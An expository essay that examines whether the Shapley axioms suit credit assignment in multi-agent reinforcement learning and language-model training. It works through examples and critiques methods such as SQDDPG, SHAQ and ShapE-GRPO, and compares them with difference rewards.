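# Whether the Shapley Axioms Are the Right Requirements for Credit Used in Training

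## Dividing a payoff and training a learner

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among the people who earned it together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) calls it a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. Machine learning researchers use it to explain a model's prediction by dividing that prediction among the inputs.

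Researchers also use the Shapley value in training. When several agents earn one reward together, a training method has to decide how much credit each of them gets. Credit is the number that the method assigns to one agent, action or output as its part in the shared reward. The Shapley value is an attractive candidate because it is provably the only rule that satisfies four reasonable-looking requirements, the Shapley axioms. But Shapley wrote those requirements for dividing payoffs, and a number that is good for that purpose may or may not be good for improving a learner.

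### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to each group S of players, called a coalition. In economics, v(S) is what the members of S could earn by themselves. In training, it is the reward obtained when only the players in S take part. The empty coalition earns nothing, so v(∅) = 0. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is what i adds by joining it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

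That number depends on who is already there. Airiau, in *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three players who earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 90, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three earn 120. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, and each receives whatever the total rises by at that moment. There are six possible orders:

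| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 90 | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 50 | 0 | 70 | 120 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 120 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 | 120 |

Player 2 gets 90 by arriving just after player 1 and nothing by arriving first, so credit based on any single order depends on when a player happens to arrive. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each player's credit over all the orders.

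Listing orders gets tedious, and the usual formula groups them by which players came before i:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S ⊆ N that leave out i.

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! ways, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. For player 1 above, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for {2}, 1/6 for {3} and 1/3 for {2, 3}. That gives 0 + 90/6 + 80/6 + 50/3 = 45, as before. The sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each player, which is over 500 million for 30 players, so practical methods sample from it.

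### The four axioms

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, set out the axioms in their modern form. With v(∅) = 0 they are:

- *Efficiency.* The credits add up to the total: Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N).
- *Symmetry.* Two players who add the same to every coalition get the same credit: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
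- *Null player.* A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- *Additivity.* Credit for the sum of two games is the sum of the credits in each: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Efficiency here has nothing to do with speed or cost. The axioms' names and groupings vary a little. Some writers call the null player a "dummy", and many replace additivity with linearity, which also covers weighted sums of the two games. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) explains that Shapley's own list had three axioms because a single "carrier" axiom covered both efficiency and null player.

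Symmetry can give surprising answers. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. Passing a measure takes a simple majority, so any two parties can pass one together but no party can alone. C therefore adds as much to every coalition as A or B does, and each party's Shapley value is 1/3.

Shapley proved that the average over arrival orders is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The uniqueness is the interesting part, because it is easy to check that the average satisfies them. For example, the payments in any one order add up to v(N), so their averages do too.

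For any non-empty group T of players, the "unanimity game" on T pays 1 if everyone in T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change the outcome, so they get 0 by the null player axiom. Players in T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts by symmetry. These amounts add up to 1 by efficiency, so each player in T gets 1/|T|. If the game pays c instead of 1, whether c is positive or negative, each gets c/|T| by the same reasoning.

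Every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games in exactly one way, because a game is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty group, and the 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games are linearly independent. By additivity, a player's credit in the whole game must be the sum of their credits in these pieces, which the axioms already fix. In the three-player example, the pieces are 90 for {1, 2}, 80 for {1, 3}, 70 for {2, 3} and −120 for the full group, since the pairs' pieces add up to 240 and the three players together earn only 120. Player 1 gets half of 90, half of 80 and a third of −120, which is 45 + 40 − 40 = 45.

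Pradeep Dubey's 1975 paper *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* gave a simple proof that only the Shapley value satisfies Shapley's axioms across all games, including those in which two groups earn less together than they would separately. This matters for training because adding an agent can easily reduce what a group earns.

Each of the four axioms excludes a rule that satisfies the other three. Without symmetry, one could use a single fixed arrival order, which gives 0, 90 and 30 in the example. Without additivity, one could split the total equally among all players who are not null players. Without efficiency, one could use the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight in the average. In the example it gives 55, 50 and 45, which add up to 150 when there is only 120 to divide. Without the null player axiom, one could split the total equally among all players. This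 equal split satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity but gives a share to players who contributed nothing, so the null player axiom is not a consequence of the other three, contrary to Beechey and colleagues' description.

### What the axioms were for

In 1953, Shapley asked how much the prospect of having to play a given game is worth to a player. Game theory assumed that players could value any prospect they faced, which should include the prospect of playing another game. *A value for n-person games* assumes that utility is objective and transferable between players, that games are cooperative, and that the characteristic function v describes them adequately.

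The reading as a fair division came easily. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, considered a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labour. Say there are two peasants, and that one of them working alone brings in a crop worth 60 and both together bring in 90. Averaging over arrival orders gives the landlord 50 and each peasant 20. Shapley called this a "fair division" and compared it with pure competition, where each labourer's wage equals the marginal product at full production. Here that is 90 − 60 = 30, which leaves 30 for the landlord. (Difference rewards, one of the main rivals to Shapley credit in training, start from the same subtraction.)

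On either reading, v is known before it is divided and does not depend on the shares. In the peasants' case, the corn has already been harvested. The four axioms do not cover how this year's shares might affect how hard the peasants work next year.

### The learner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, and the environment returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it depends on parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected reward J(θ).

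The policy gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which to change θ so that J rises fastest. Nobody can usually compute it directly, because that would require knowing how the environment turns actions into rewards. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to estimate it from samples alone, with a family of methods called REINFORCE. The agent draws an action a from its policy π, receives a reward R, and the method changes θ in proportion to

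(R − b) × ∇ log π(a).

The second factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The first determines how hard to push, and whether to push forwards or backwards. The number b is a baseline, and Williams proved that the average of these updates points along the true gradient whatever b is, provided b does not depend on the action under judgement. The reason fits on one line. The baseline's average effect is

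Σₐ π(a) × b × ∇ log π(a) = b × ∇ Σₐ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

So a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and it can greatly reduce the variance. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and action 1 earns 100 while action 0 earns 98. In the simplest parametrisation, where θ is a single number passed through the logistic function, ∇ log π is +½ after action 1 and −½ after action 0. Without a baseline, the updates are +50 and −49. Their average, +0.5, is correct, but the learner would need thousands of samples to estimate it because the individual updates are about a hundred times larger. With a baseline of 99, the updates are (+1)(+½) and (−1)(−½), so both equal +0.5.

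A common choice for b, and the one that Stanford's *Policy Gradients* course notes recommend, is the reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Williams admitted that his theorem gives no basis for choosing between baselines, but experiments had already shown that a baseline that tracks recent rewards could greatly speed up learning.

Subtracting 99 from a payoff of 100 improves a training signal, but a claimant in a division problem would lose almost all of their payment.

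### One reward for a whole team

Williams designed REINFORCE with a team in mind. The agents were the units of a neural network, each making its own random choice, and all of them received the same reward. The theorem shows that if every agent treats the team's reward as its own, each agent's average update is still in a direction that increases the team's expected reward, even though the credit is never divided. However, Williams also reported that REINFORCE is "generally very slow even when it succeeds".

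A team of three is enough to see where the time goes. Each agent either works or idles, with even odds, and the team's reward is the number of agents who work. Working is always the better choice. The average reward is 1.5, which serves as the baseline. From the side of agent 1, the possible episodes are these, with positive updates making work more likely:

| Agent 1 | Teammates who work | Probability | Team reward | Update for agent 1 |
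|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | −0.25 |
| works | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | +0.25 |
| works | 2 | 1/8 | 3 | +0.75 |
| idles | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | +0.75 |
| idles | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 |
| idles | 2 | 1/8 | 2 | −0.25 |

The average update is +0.25, as it should be, but in a quarter of all episodes the update has the wrong sign. When agent 1 works and both teammates idle, the reward is below average, so the method discourages work. When agent 1 idles while both teammates work, the method encourages idling.

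All of this noise comes from the teammates, because agent 1's own choice contributes exactly +0.25 to every update. In a team of N such agents, the average update, which is the signal, stays at 0.25, while the variance is (N − 1)/16. The noise is therefore as large as the signal even after averaging N − 1 episodes. With 101 agents, the typical error in a single update is ten times the signal, and about 46 per cent of updates go in the wrong direction.

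The same growth appears in less tidy settings. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) splits the variance of an agent's gradient estimate into a part from its own exploration and a part from the other agents' exploration, which is proportional to N − 1, and confirms the growth in a controlled congestion game. The split follows Kuba and colleagues, who bounded the extra variance due to other agents' actions in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021). Bigger teams therefore have to average over more samples to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio, as *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also concludes. More sophisticated methods have the problem too. MAPPO and MADDPG, two well-known algorithms for training teams, judge each agent by an estimate based on every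 agent's actions, and *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces noise in the updates to that choice.

Variance alone can mislead, though. Suppose the team earns 1 only if all N agents work, and 0 otherwise. If each agent works with even odds and there is no baseline, nearly every update is zero, so the variance shrinks as the team grows, but the signal shrinks faster than the noise. Matching signal to noise now takes 2ᴺ − 1 episodes, which is 1,023 for ten agents, compared with 9 in the team that earns 1 per worker. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe et al., 2017) makes this point with a similar team of agents choosing between two actions. The variance falls as N grows, but the chance that a step goes in the right direction falls exponentially.

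Better credit can remove the noise completely in the team that earns 1 per worker. If each agent gets 1 for working and 0 for idling, with a baseline of ½, every update is exactly +0.25, however large the team. The Shapley value produces these credits, and so does subtracting what the team would have earned without the agent from what it did earn. The two rules give different credits only when one agent's contribution depends on what the others do, as it did for the three players who earned 120. An equal split of the reward passes three of Shapley's four axioms, but it is the broadcast signal divided by N, so it has the same ratio of signal to noise as the broadcast signal.

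### Explaining a result and changing the next one

Reinforcement learning now uses the Shapley value in both ways, with the same formula. Beechey and colleagues use it to explain an agent. They treat the features that the agent observes, such as the speed of a vehicle, as the players. The credits show a person how much each feature influenced the agent's behaviour or its results, but they don't change the policy.

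Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the Shapley value for training. They treat the agents as the players and use the credits to guide updates to each agent's policy. They justify the choice in terms of payoffs, calling the Shapley value a "golden standard" for distributing benefits fairly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, use the axioms themselves as constraints on what each agent learns, in teams that include agents the trainer does not control.

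An explanation describes a result that has already happened and can be checked against it. A training signal changes how the learner acts next, so it has to be judged by the policy it produces. Changing the policy also changes v, because what a coalition earns depends on how its members act.

A number can be a good training signal but a poor account of who earned what. Telling all three agents that the team scored 2 doesn't show who worked, but on average it moves each of them towards working. Reporting +1 and −1 for actions that earned 100 and 98 misstates what they earned, but it is a better training signal than the raw payoffs. Shapley's theorem picks out one division for each fixed v, and neither the policy nor its gradient appears in the theorem.

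## The case for Shapley credit in training

The argument for using the Shapley value in training is that it avoids the faults of simpler rules. A shared reward gives credit to players who did nothing. Removing one player and measuring how far the reward falls corrects this, but the result is misleading when players depend on one another. Averaging a player's effect on the reward over many coalitions avoids both problems, and Shapley's axioms give a reason for choosing one particular average.

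### Free riders and hidden contributors

*ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with shared rewards as free-riding. Suppose a language model suggests four ideas, and the reward for the set depends on the best one. If one idea is brilliant, the other three get the same high reward, and training makes all four more likely. Feedback is also scarce, because a model that can generate N ideas and offers K at a time has on the order of Nᴷ possible answers to explore and gets only one number for each answer it tries.

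Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already made the same complaint about teams of agents in *Shapley Q-Value* (2020). They pointed out that a shared reward amounts to an equal split, in which the shares add up to the total but misstate what each agent contributed.

Free-riding slows learning by adding noise. But as in the team of workers and idlers, it doesn't make the average update wrong, because a poor idea appears with brilliant ones in some answers and without them in others.

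Taking one player away removes much of that noise, but it can miss how players interact. Suppose either of two agents can open a door, and the team earns 1 if the door opens. Removing either agent changes nothing, so each gets 0 even though they opened the door. If the door needs both agents, removing either one loses the whole reward, so each gets 1 and the credits add up to 2. The Shapley value gives each agent ½ in both cases.

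Li and colleagues' main objection to COMA, a 2018 method that compares an agent's action with the average over the other actions it could have taken, is that it treats cooperating agents as independent units. They argue that a method should measure what changes when whole sets of agents are absent.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, use the term "mutual masking" for the case of the door that either agent can open. They train language models on mathematics problems and value a set of sampled answers by how many different correct lines of reasoning it covers. By their measure, M correct answers with identical reasoning are worth log(1 + ηM), where η is a constant. With η = 1, four such answers are worth 1.61 in total, and removing one lowers the total by only 0.22. The Shapley value gives each of the four 0.40. A fifth correct answer with completely different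 reasoning would get 0.69, whether it was credited by its Shapley value or by how much removing it lowers the total.

Their method then rescales the credits to add up to the total reward, so only the ratios between them matter. Both rules give an answer with new reasoning more credit than a duplicate, about three times as much under removal and 1.7 times as much under the Shapley value. In their ablation, replacing the Shapley value with removal lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

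There are many ways to average over coalitions, and the axioms give reasons to choose the Shapley value. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) divides a language model's reward among pieces of its text, and cites the four axioms to call the Shapley value "a principled choice for fair credit allocation". *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a reason more closely tied to learning, arguing that if the credits agents learn as targets don't add up to the team's return, the surplus falls on the agents arbitrarily. Computing Shapley credits, which do add up, takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ evaluations where a difference reward needs one. Some methods avoid this computation. For example, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its credit as an approximation of the Shapley value but computes a single removal for each agent.

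The uniqueness theorem supports Shapley credit only for someone who already wants all four axioms. Advocates mostly borrow the axioms from fair division and then rely on experimental results to make their case.

### Shapley Q-value

The Q-value of an action is the total future reward that a team can expect after taking it. Wang and colleagues defined a Q-value for every coalition and gave each agent its Shapley share. The environment only returns a reward for the whole team, so their method, SQDDPG, has to estimate the rest with neural networks:

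1. Draw a random order of the agents. Those who come before agent i form the coalition.
2. Feed a network the state and the actions of agent i and the coalition, with zeros in place of everybody else's actions. The output is an estimate of i's marginal contribution. (Subtracting one learned Q-value from another would be less stable.)
3. Average M such estimates to get agent i's credit.
4. Adjust the networks so that the credits of all agents add up to the reward just received plus the discounted sum of credits at the next step.
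5. Change each agent's policy in the direction that raises its own credit.

Efficiency is useful in step 4 because it turns the team's single reward into a target for all the networks. But that target constrains only the sum, so the networks can fit it well and still get the individual contributions wrong.

Wang and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument based on the *core*. A division is in the core if no group of players could earn more on its own than its members receive, so no group has a reason to leave. They claimed that the Shapley value is always in the core of their games, and that agents who each maximise their own share will therefore maximise the total. The second claim assumes that no agent can raise its share at the expense of the others.

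The claim about the core also fails as stated, because Wang and colleagues' condition on the games is too weak. They require only that two separate groups earn at least as much together as apart. The three-player game with a total of 120 satisfies this. Its Shapley value is 45, 40 and 35, so players 1 and 2 receive 85 between them, but they could earn 90 without player 3. The guarantee needs a *convex* game, in which a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. This game is not convex, because player 1 adds 90 to player 2 alone but only 50 to players 2 and 3.

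The core argument is in tension with the argument from mutual masking. Contributions shrink whenever players can substitute for one another, so the core argument doesn't apply to the games where removing a single player hides the most. It is also unclear why the core should matter in training, since agents can't leave the team.

The experiments were small but encouraging. When three agents had to spread out over three targets, SQDDPG learned faster than COMA, MADDPG and two methods in which agents learn independently, though Wang and colleagues expected most of the other methods to catch up with more training. In a traffic simulation, SQDDPG avoided collisions in 87.0 per cent of episodes on the hardest version, compared with 85.3 per cent for COMA and 84.2 per cent for MADDPG. On the easiest version, MADDPG did slightly better than SQDDPG, at 93.7 per cent compared with 93.3. The traffic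 runs used M = 1, so each credit was calculated from a single random coalition, without averaging.

"Shapley Q-value: A Local Reward Approach to Solve Global Reward Games" also tests whether the credits are fair. In a game where three predators chase one prey, a predator closer to the prey should presumably get more credit. The correlation between credit and closeness was 0.32 for SQDDPG, the paper's Shapley-based method, 0.13 for COMA and about 0.01 for MADDPG. SQDDPG had the highest correlation, but 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and the test evaluates the credits as an explanation, not as a training signal.

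### Successors to Shapley Q-value

Li and colleagues thought SQDDPG performed poorly because it treats agents as if they acted one after another. Their method, Shapley Counterfactual Credits, first trains one network to estimate the Q-value of the whole team's actions. To measure a set of agents' contribution, it replaces their actions with a default (a vector of zeros) and records how far the estimate falls. Agent i's marginal contribution to a set is the fall with i in the set minus the fall without i. The method averages this over five random sets at every time step and trains each agent's own network to predict the average.

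They tested it on StarCraft II battles, in which each agent controls one unit. Two of the rivals use *value decomposition*: VDN learns a value for each agent and assumes that the team's value is their sum, while QMIX combines them with a more flexible increasing function. The mean win rates, in per cent, were:

| Map | COMA | VDN | QMIX | SQDDPG | Shapley Counterfactual Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
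| 3m | 96 | 100 | 100 | 65 | 99 |
| 8m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| 2s3z | 45 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| 1c3s5z | 15 | 85 | 90 | 2 | 60 |
| 3s5z | 3 | 69 | 67 | 1 | 90 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The new method clearly performs best on the last two maps, which Li and colleagues attribute to the way the Shapley value handles cooperation. On 1c3s5z it does worse than both decomposition methods, and they suggest this is because individual skill matters more on that map. We can't tell from the table whether the credit rule explains these results, because the methods differ in much more than that. An ablation could test this, but they ran theirs only on the three easy maps. On those maps, the Shapley average made learning steadier. It also helped on 3m and 8m, but lost its advantage on 2s3z.

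SQDDPG uses the same axioms but has nearly the worst record in the table. Performance evidently depends a great deal on how well a method estimates the coalition values.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, moved the idea to Q-learning, where each agent learns a value for every action and picks the highest. They defined a Shapley value from what each coalition could earn if its members acted optimally. In practice, SHAQ adjusts the agents' values Qᵢ so that

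Σᵢ δᵢ Qᵢ (now) matches R + γ Σᵢ max Qᵢ (next step),

where R is the team's reward and γ discounts the future. The factor δᵢ is 1 if agent i took the action it values most. Otherwise it is a learned number that depends on randomly sampled coalitions. If δᵢ is always 1, SHAQ turns into VDN, so the Shapley part only affects how the method treats actions that an agent itself rates below its best.

Oddly, the theory implies that when all agents act optimally, each gets an equal share of the team's value, regardless of its role. Wang and colleagues call this "extremely fair", but Shapley values are not equal in general, as the shares of 45, 40 and 35 show. Their theory includes an offset for each agent so that a null player, which contributes nothing, can get zero. However, it requires every offset to be non-negative and a positively weighted sum of the offsets to be zero, so every offset must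 be zero. A null player would then get the same share as everyone else.

SHAQ nevertheless performed well. In one game, two predators had to catch a prey together, and a lone attempt incurred a team penalty. SHAQ learned the task at every penalty tested, while COMA failed and QMIX did worse as the penalty grew. On StarCraft, SHAQ beat COMA, VDN and QMIX on all six maps in the main comparison, but lost to a weighted version of QMIX on one of them. VDN did well on four of the six.

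Some later work than SQDDPG and SHAQ uses the Shapley value more cautiously. In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a base salary plus a bonus from companies. They divide half of the team's value equally and the other half by the Shapley value. This division can fall outside the core of a convex game, although they say it never does. For example, if agent 1 earns 1 alone and agent 2 adds nothing, agent 1 gets ¾ and would do better by leaving. Agent 2 gets ¼, which also violates the null player axiom.

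Their algorithm, HIS, moves each agent's policy in a direction that raises the whole team's value, then adds a second adjustment based on the agent's Shapley credit for actions stored from earlier training. HIS outperformed its rivals, including the shared-reward methods MAPPO and HASAC, on all 21 simulated control tasks, which were mostly robot locomotion and two-handed manipulation. In an ablation on three tasks, replacing the Shapley credit with the shared value made HIS perform worse, and so did using Shapley credit alone. They attribute the second result to Shapley estimates being inaccurate when agents depend strongly on one another, which is the situation that was supposed to favour the Shapley value.

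In their 2026 work on open teams, Wang and colleagues build the axioms directly into training. To enforce efficiency, they set each agent's reward to the team's reward minus the part that its teammates' learned values account for. To enforce symmetry, they structure the networks so that relabelling the agents only relabels their values. Enforcing all the axioms worked best in most of their tests, but agents trained without the efficiency axiom did as well or better when they met unfamiliar types of teammates.

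### ShapE-GRPO

In the multi-agent methods, a neural network estimates the coalition values. Ai and colleagues found a setting where these values are known exactly, so their work is the cleanest modern case for Shapley credit.

The case for Shapley credit starts from GRPO, a standard method for training language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and computes an *advantage* for each one, (R − mean) / standard deviation, where R is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The update then gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same weight, which is that answer's advantage.

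Ai and colleagues consider answers that give some reasoning and then K candidates, such as places to visit or programs to try. The user picks one, so the reward for the set is the reward of its best candidate, and a good set should cover different tastes. For a weekend near Seattle, two national parks and the Boeing factory tour make a better set than three national parks, even if each park is more popular than the tour.

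In ShapE-GRPO, the players are the K candidates, and a coalition's value is the highest rating in it. Each candidate's tokens get K times that candidate's Shapley value as their reward, while the reasoning tokens keep the reward of the whole set, R. The Shapley values average R/K, so multiplying them by K keeps the candidates' rewards on the same scale as before.

If three candidates have ratings of 5, 4 and 3, the set's reward of 5 splits into layers. Any of the three would have earned the first 3 points, so they get 1 point each. Either of the top two would have earned the fourth point, so they get ½ each. Only the best candidate would have earned the fifth point, so it gets all of that point.

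| Rating | Reward under GRPO | Loss if removed | Shapley value | Reward under ShapE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

In general, sort the ratings so that R₁ ≥ R₂ ≥ … ≥ R_K, and set R_{K+1} = 0. The candidate in place j then receives

K × Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₊₁) / k, summed over k from j to K.

Additivity allows the split into layers, and symmetry divides each layer equally among the k candidates that could have earned it. If ratings are only 0 or 1 and m candidates are correct, each correct one gets K/m and the rest get nothing.

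Computing this takes on the order of K² operations, or K if the ratings are 0 or 1, while the general formula goes through 2ᴷ coalitions. The saving is tiny for the four candidates in the experiments. The bigger advantage is that the coalition values come from ratings the trainer already has, so nothing needs to be estimated.

Ai and colleagues give a reason for each axiom. Efficiency makes the credits add up to the overall reward. Symmetry means that the order of the candidates doesn't matter. Additivity suits rewards that themselves add up, such as a user's clicks on several recommendations. The null player axiom prevents free-riding by giving incorrect candidates no reward. More precisely, their Proposition 4.2 shows that a candidate with a rating of 0 never gets a positive advantage, though a mediocre candidate still can. The one rated 4 above receives 4.5, more than its own rating, although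 the set would have earned just as much without it.

Ai and colleagues also derive their Proposition 4.1 from efficiency. If all candidates in an answer have the same length, the advantages of its tokens add up to the same total under ShapE-GRPO as under GRPO. This doesn't establish their conclusion that ShapE-GRPO adds no bias compared with GRPO, because the gradient multiplies each token's advantage by that token's own direction, ∇ log π, before summing. For example, if an answer has two candidates of one token each, one correct and one incorrect, GRPO weights the tokens 1 and 1, and ShapE-GRPO weights them 2 and 0, leaving aside the mean and standard deviation, which are the same for both methods. Both pairs add up to 2, but GRPO's update is g₁ + g₂ and ShapE-GRPO's is 2g₁, where g₁ and g₂ are the directions for the correct and incorrect tokens. Equal totals alone therefore don't show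 that the gradient is unchanged, even on average, or that following it still increases the expected reward of the set.

### How well ShapE-GRPO worked

Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give four candidates in each answer on three kinds of task. GPT-5.2 graded the summaries of scientific papers (ACLSum, with 150 papers for training and 100 for testing). For data science programs (DS-1000, with 600 problems for training and 400 for testing), the reward was 1 if any of the four programs passed the tests. For film recommendations (about 800 users each for training and testing), the reward was the user's Netflix rating out of five, or 0 for a film the user had not rated. They ran the film task with and without the user's earlier ratings in the prompt.

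Besides GRPO, they compared a winner-takes-all rule that rewards only the best candidate and splits the reward evenly in a tie. The figures are average set rewards on the test data:

| Training method | Summaries | Programs | Films, with history | Films, without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 0.398 | 2.872 | 3.395 |
| Winner-takes-all | 0.642 | 0.418 | 3.550 | 2.497 |
| GRPO | 0.658 | 0.465 | 3.710 | 3.627 |
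| ShapE-GRPO | 0.672 | 0.510 | 4.141 | 3.821 |

ShapE-GRPO scored highest in every comparison. On Netflix with history, its scores levelled off after about 160 training steps, compared with 240 for GRPO, and fluctuated much less. With Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, it also beat GRPO on all four tasks: 0.780 against 0.707 on ACLSum, 0.278 against 0.205 on DS-1000, and 4.027 with history and 4.071 without against 3.783 on Netflix. Compared with the gains for Qwen3-8B, those for Llama were smaller on Netflix with history and larger on the other three tasks.

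These are good results, but it is hard to say how much the Shapley value contributed to them. GRPO normally compares several answers to the same prompt. Ai and colleagues generated only one answer per prompt and set the mean reward to 0 in that case, so their GRPO had no baseline. It raised the probability of every token in any answer with a positive reward, which made free-riding about as severe as it can be. The two methods also penalised overlong reasoning differently. ShapE-GRPO applied the penalty only to the excess tokens, while GRPO subtracted it from the reward for the entire answer. They introduced the penalty because of Qwen3's long reasoning, so this difference is less likely to explain the gains with Llama.

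The DS-1000 result is the most puzzling. A program there is either right or wrong, so winner-takes-all splits the reward evenly among the correct programs and gives the others nothing, which is also the Shapley division. As described, the two rules can differ only in scale, because ShapE-GRPO multiplies the credits by four. Yet ShapE-GRPO scored 0.510 and winner-takes-all scored 0.418. Ai and colleagues take the comparison as evidence for "coalition-aware" credit, but on this task the gap must come from the multiplier, some other detail of the training, or chance. The tables don't report the spread between runs, which would help to tell these apart.

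The experiments also leave out two simple alternatives. One is to reward each candidate with its own rating, which is enough to keep a worthless candidate from getting credit for a good one. The other is to use the loss if removed, which is 1, 0 and 0 in the example and just as easy to compute.

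## The case for difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked instead what reward each agent should pursue so that the system as a whole does well. They wanted to run large systems, such as communication networks and constellations of satellites, with many learning agents and little central control.

In an economy, too, people who pursue their own interests can leave everybody worse off. But a government has to take people's goals as given, and can only add rules and penalties. Wolpert and Tumer pointed out that the designer of artificial agents can choose the agents' goals, and so doesn't need auctions or other mechanisms that induce honesty. The same reasoning applies to fairness. A learning agent that gets less credit than it earned won't complain or leave, so its credit matters only because it affects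 what the agent learns.

### Alignment and learnability

On this view, credit needs two properties, which Tumer and Wolpert define in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. Credit is *aligned* (they say "factored") if it ranks an agent's actions exactly as the team's reward does, for any fixed actions of the teammates. An agent with aligned credit can't gain by doing something that hurts the team.

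*Learnability* is a signal-to-noise ratio. It is roughly the change in an agent's average credit when the agent switches actions, divided by the standard deviation in its credit caused by everything else.

The team's reward is perfectly aligned when every agent receives it, but its learnability is poor. In the team that earns 1 per worker, an agent that switches from idling to working adds 1 to the reward, while its teammates' choices add noise with a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/2. Learnability is therefore 2 in a team of two and 0.2 in a team of 101.

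Other rules have the opposite fault. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) considers language models that each propose an answer, with a router that picks one of them. A common rule rewards only the model whose answer the router picked. The paper proves that this trains each model to maximise its own expected reward from being picked, which can conflict with maximising the system's reward. For example, suppose there are two models and the router picks model 1 with probability 0.8. If both models are correct, model 1 receives 0.8 on average, even though the system would do just as well without it. If only model 2 is correct, model 1 receives 0, even though its presence lowers the system's expected reward by 0.8.

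Difference rewards keep the alignment of the team's reward and remove some of its noise. They subtract a term D that may depend on the teammates' actions a₋ᵢ but not on agent i's own action aᵢ:

cᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − D(a₋ᵢ).

If agent i switches to another action aᵢ′, D cancels:

cᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − cᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = R(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The credit therefore rises or falls by exactly as much as the team's reward. This holds for any D, so the designer can choose D for learnability alone.

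Tumer and Wolpert describe two choices. The *wonderful life utility* subtracts what the team would have earned if the agent had taken a fixed default action. (The name comes from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees how the world would have turned out without him.) The *aristocrat utility* subtracts the average reward over the agent's possible actions, usually weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. For the workers, with idling as the default, wonderful life credit is 1 for working and 0 for idling. Aristocrat credit is +½ for working and −½ for idling. Neither contains noise from the teammates here, though in general that noise can't be removed for every agent.

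Under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of all difference rewards. It also requires more information than the wonderful life utility, because the trainer has to know what reward every alternative action would have produced. The wonderful life utility requires this for only one alternative, a default action that someone has to choose.

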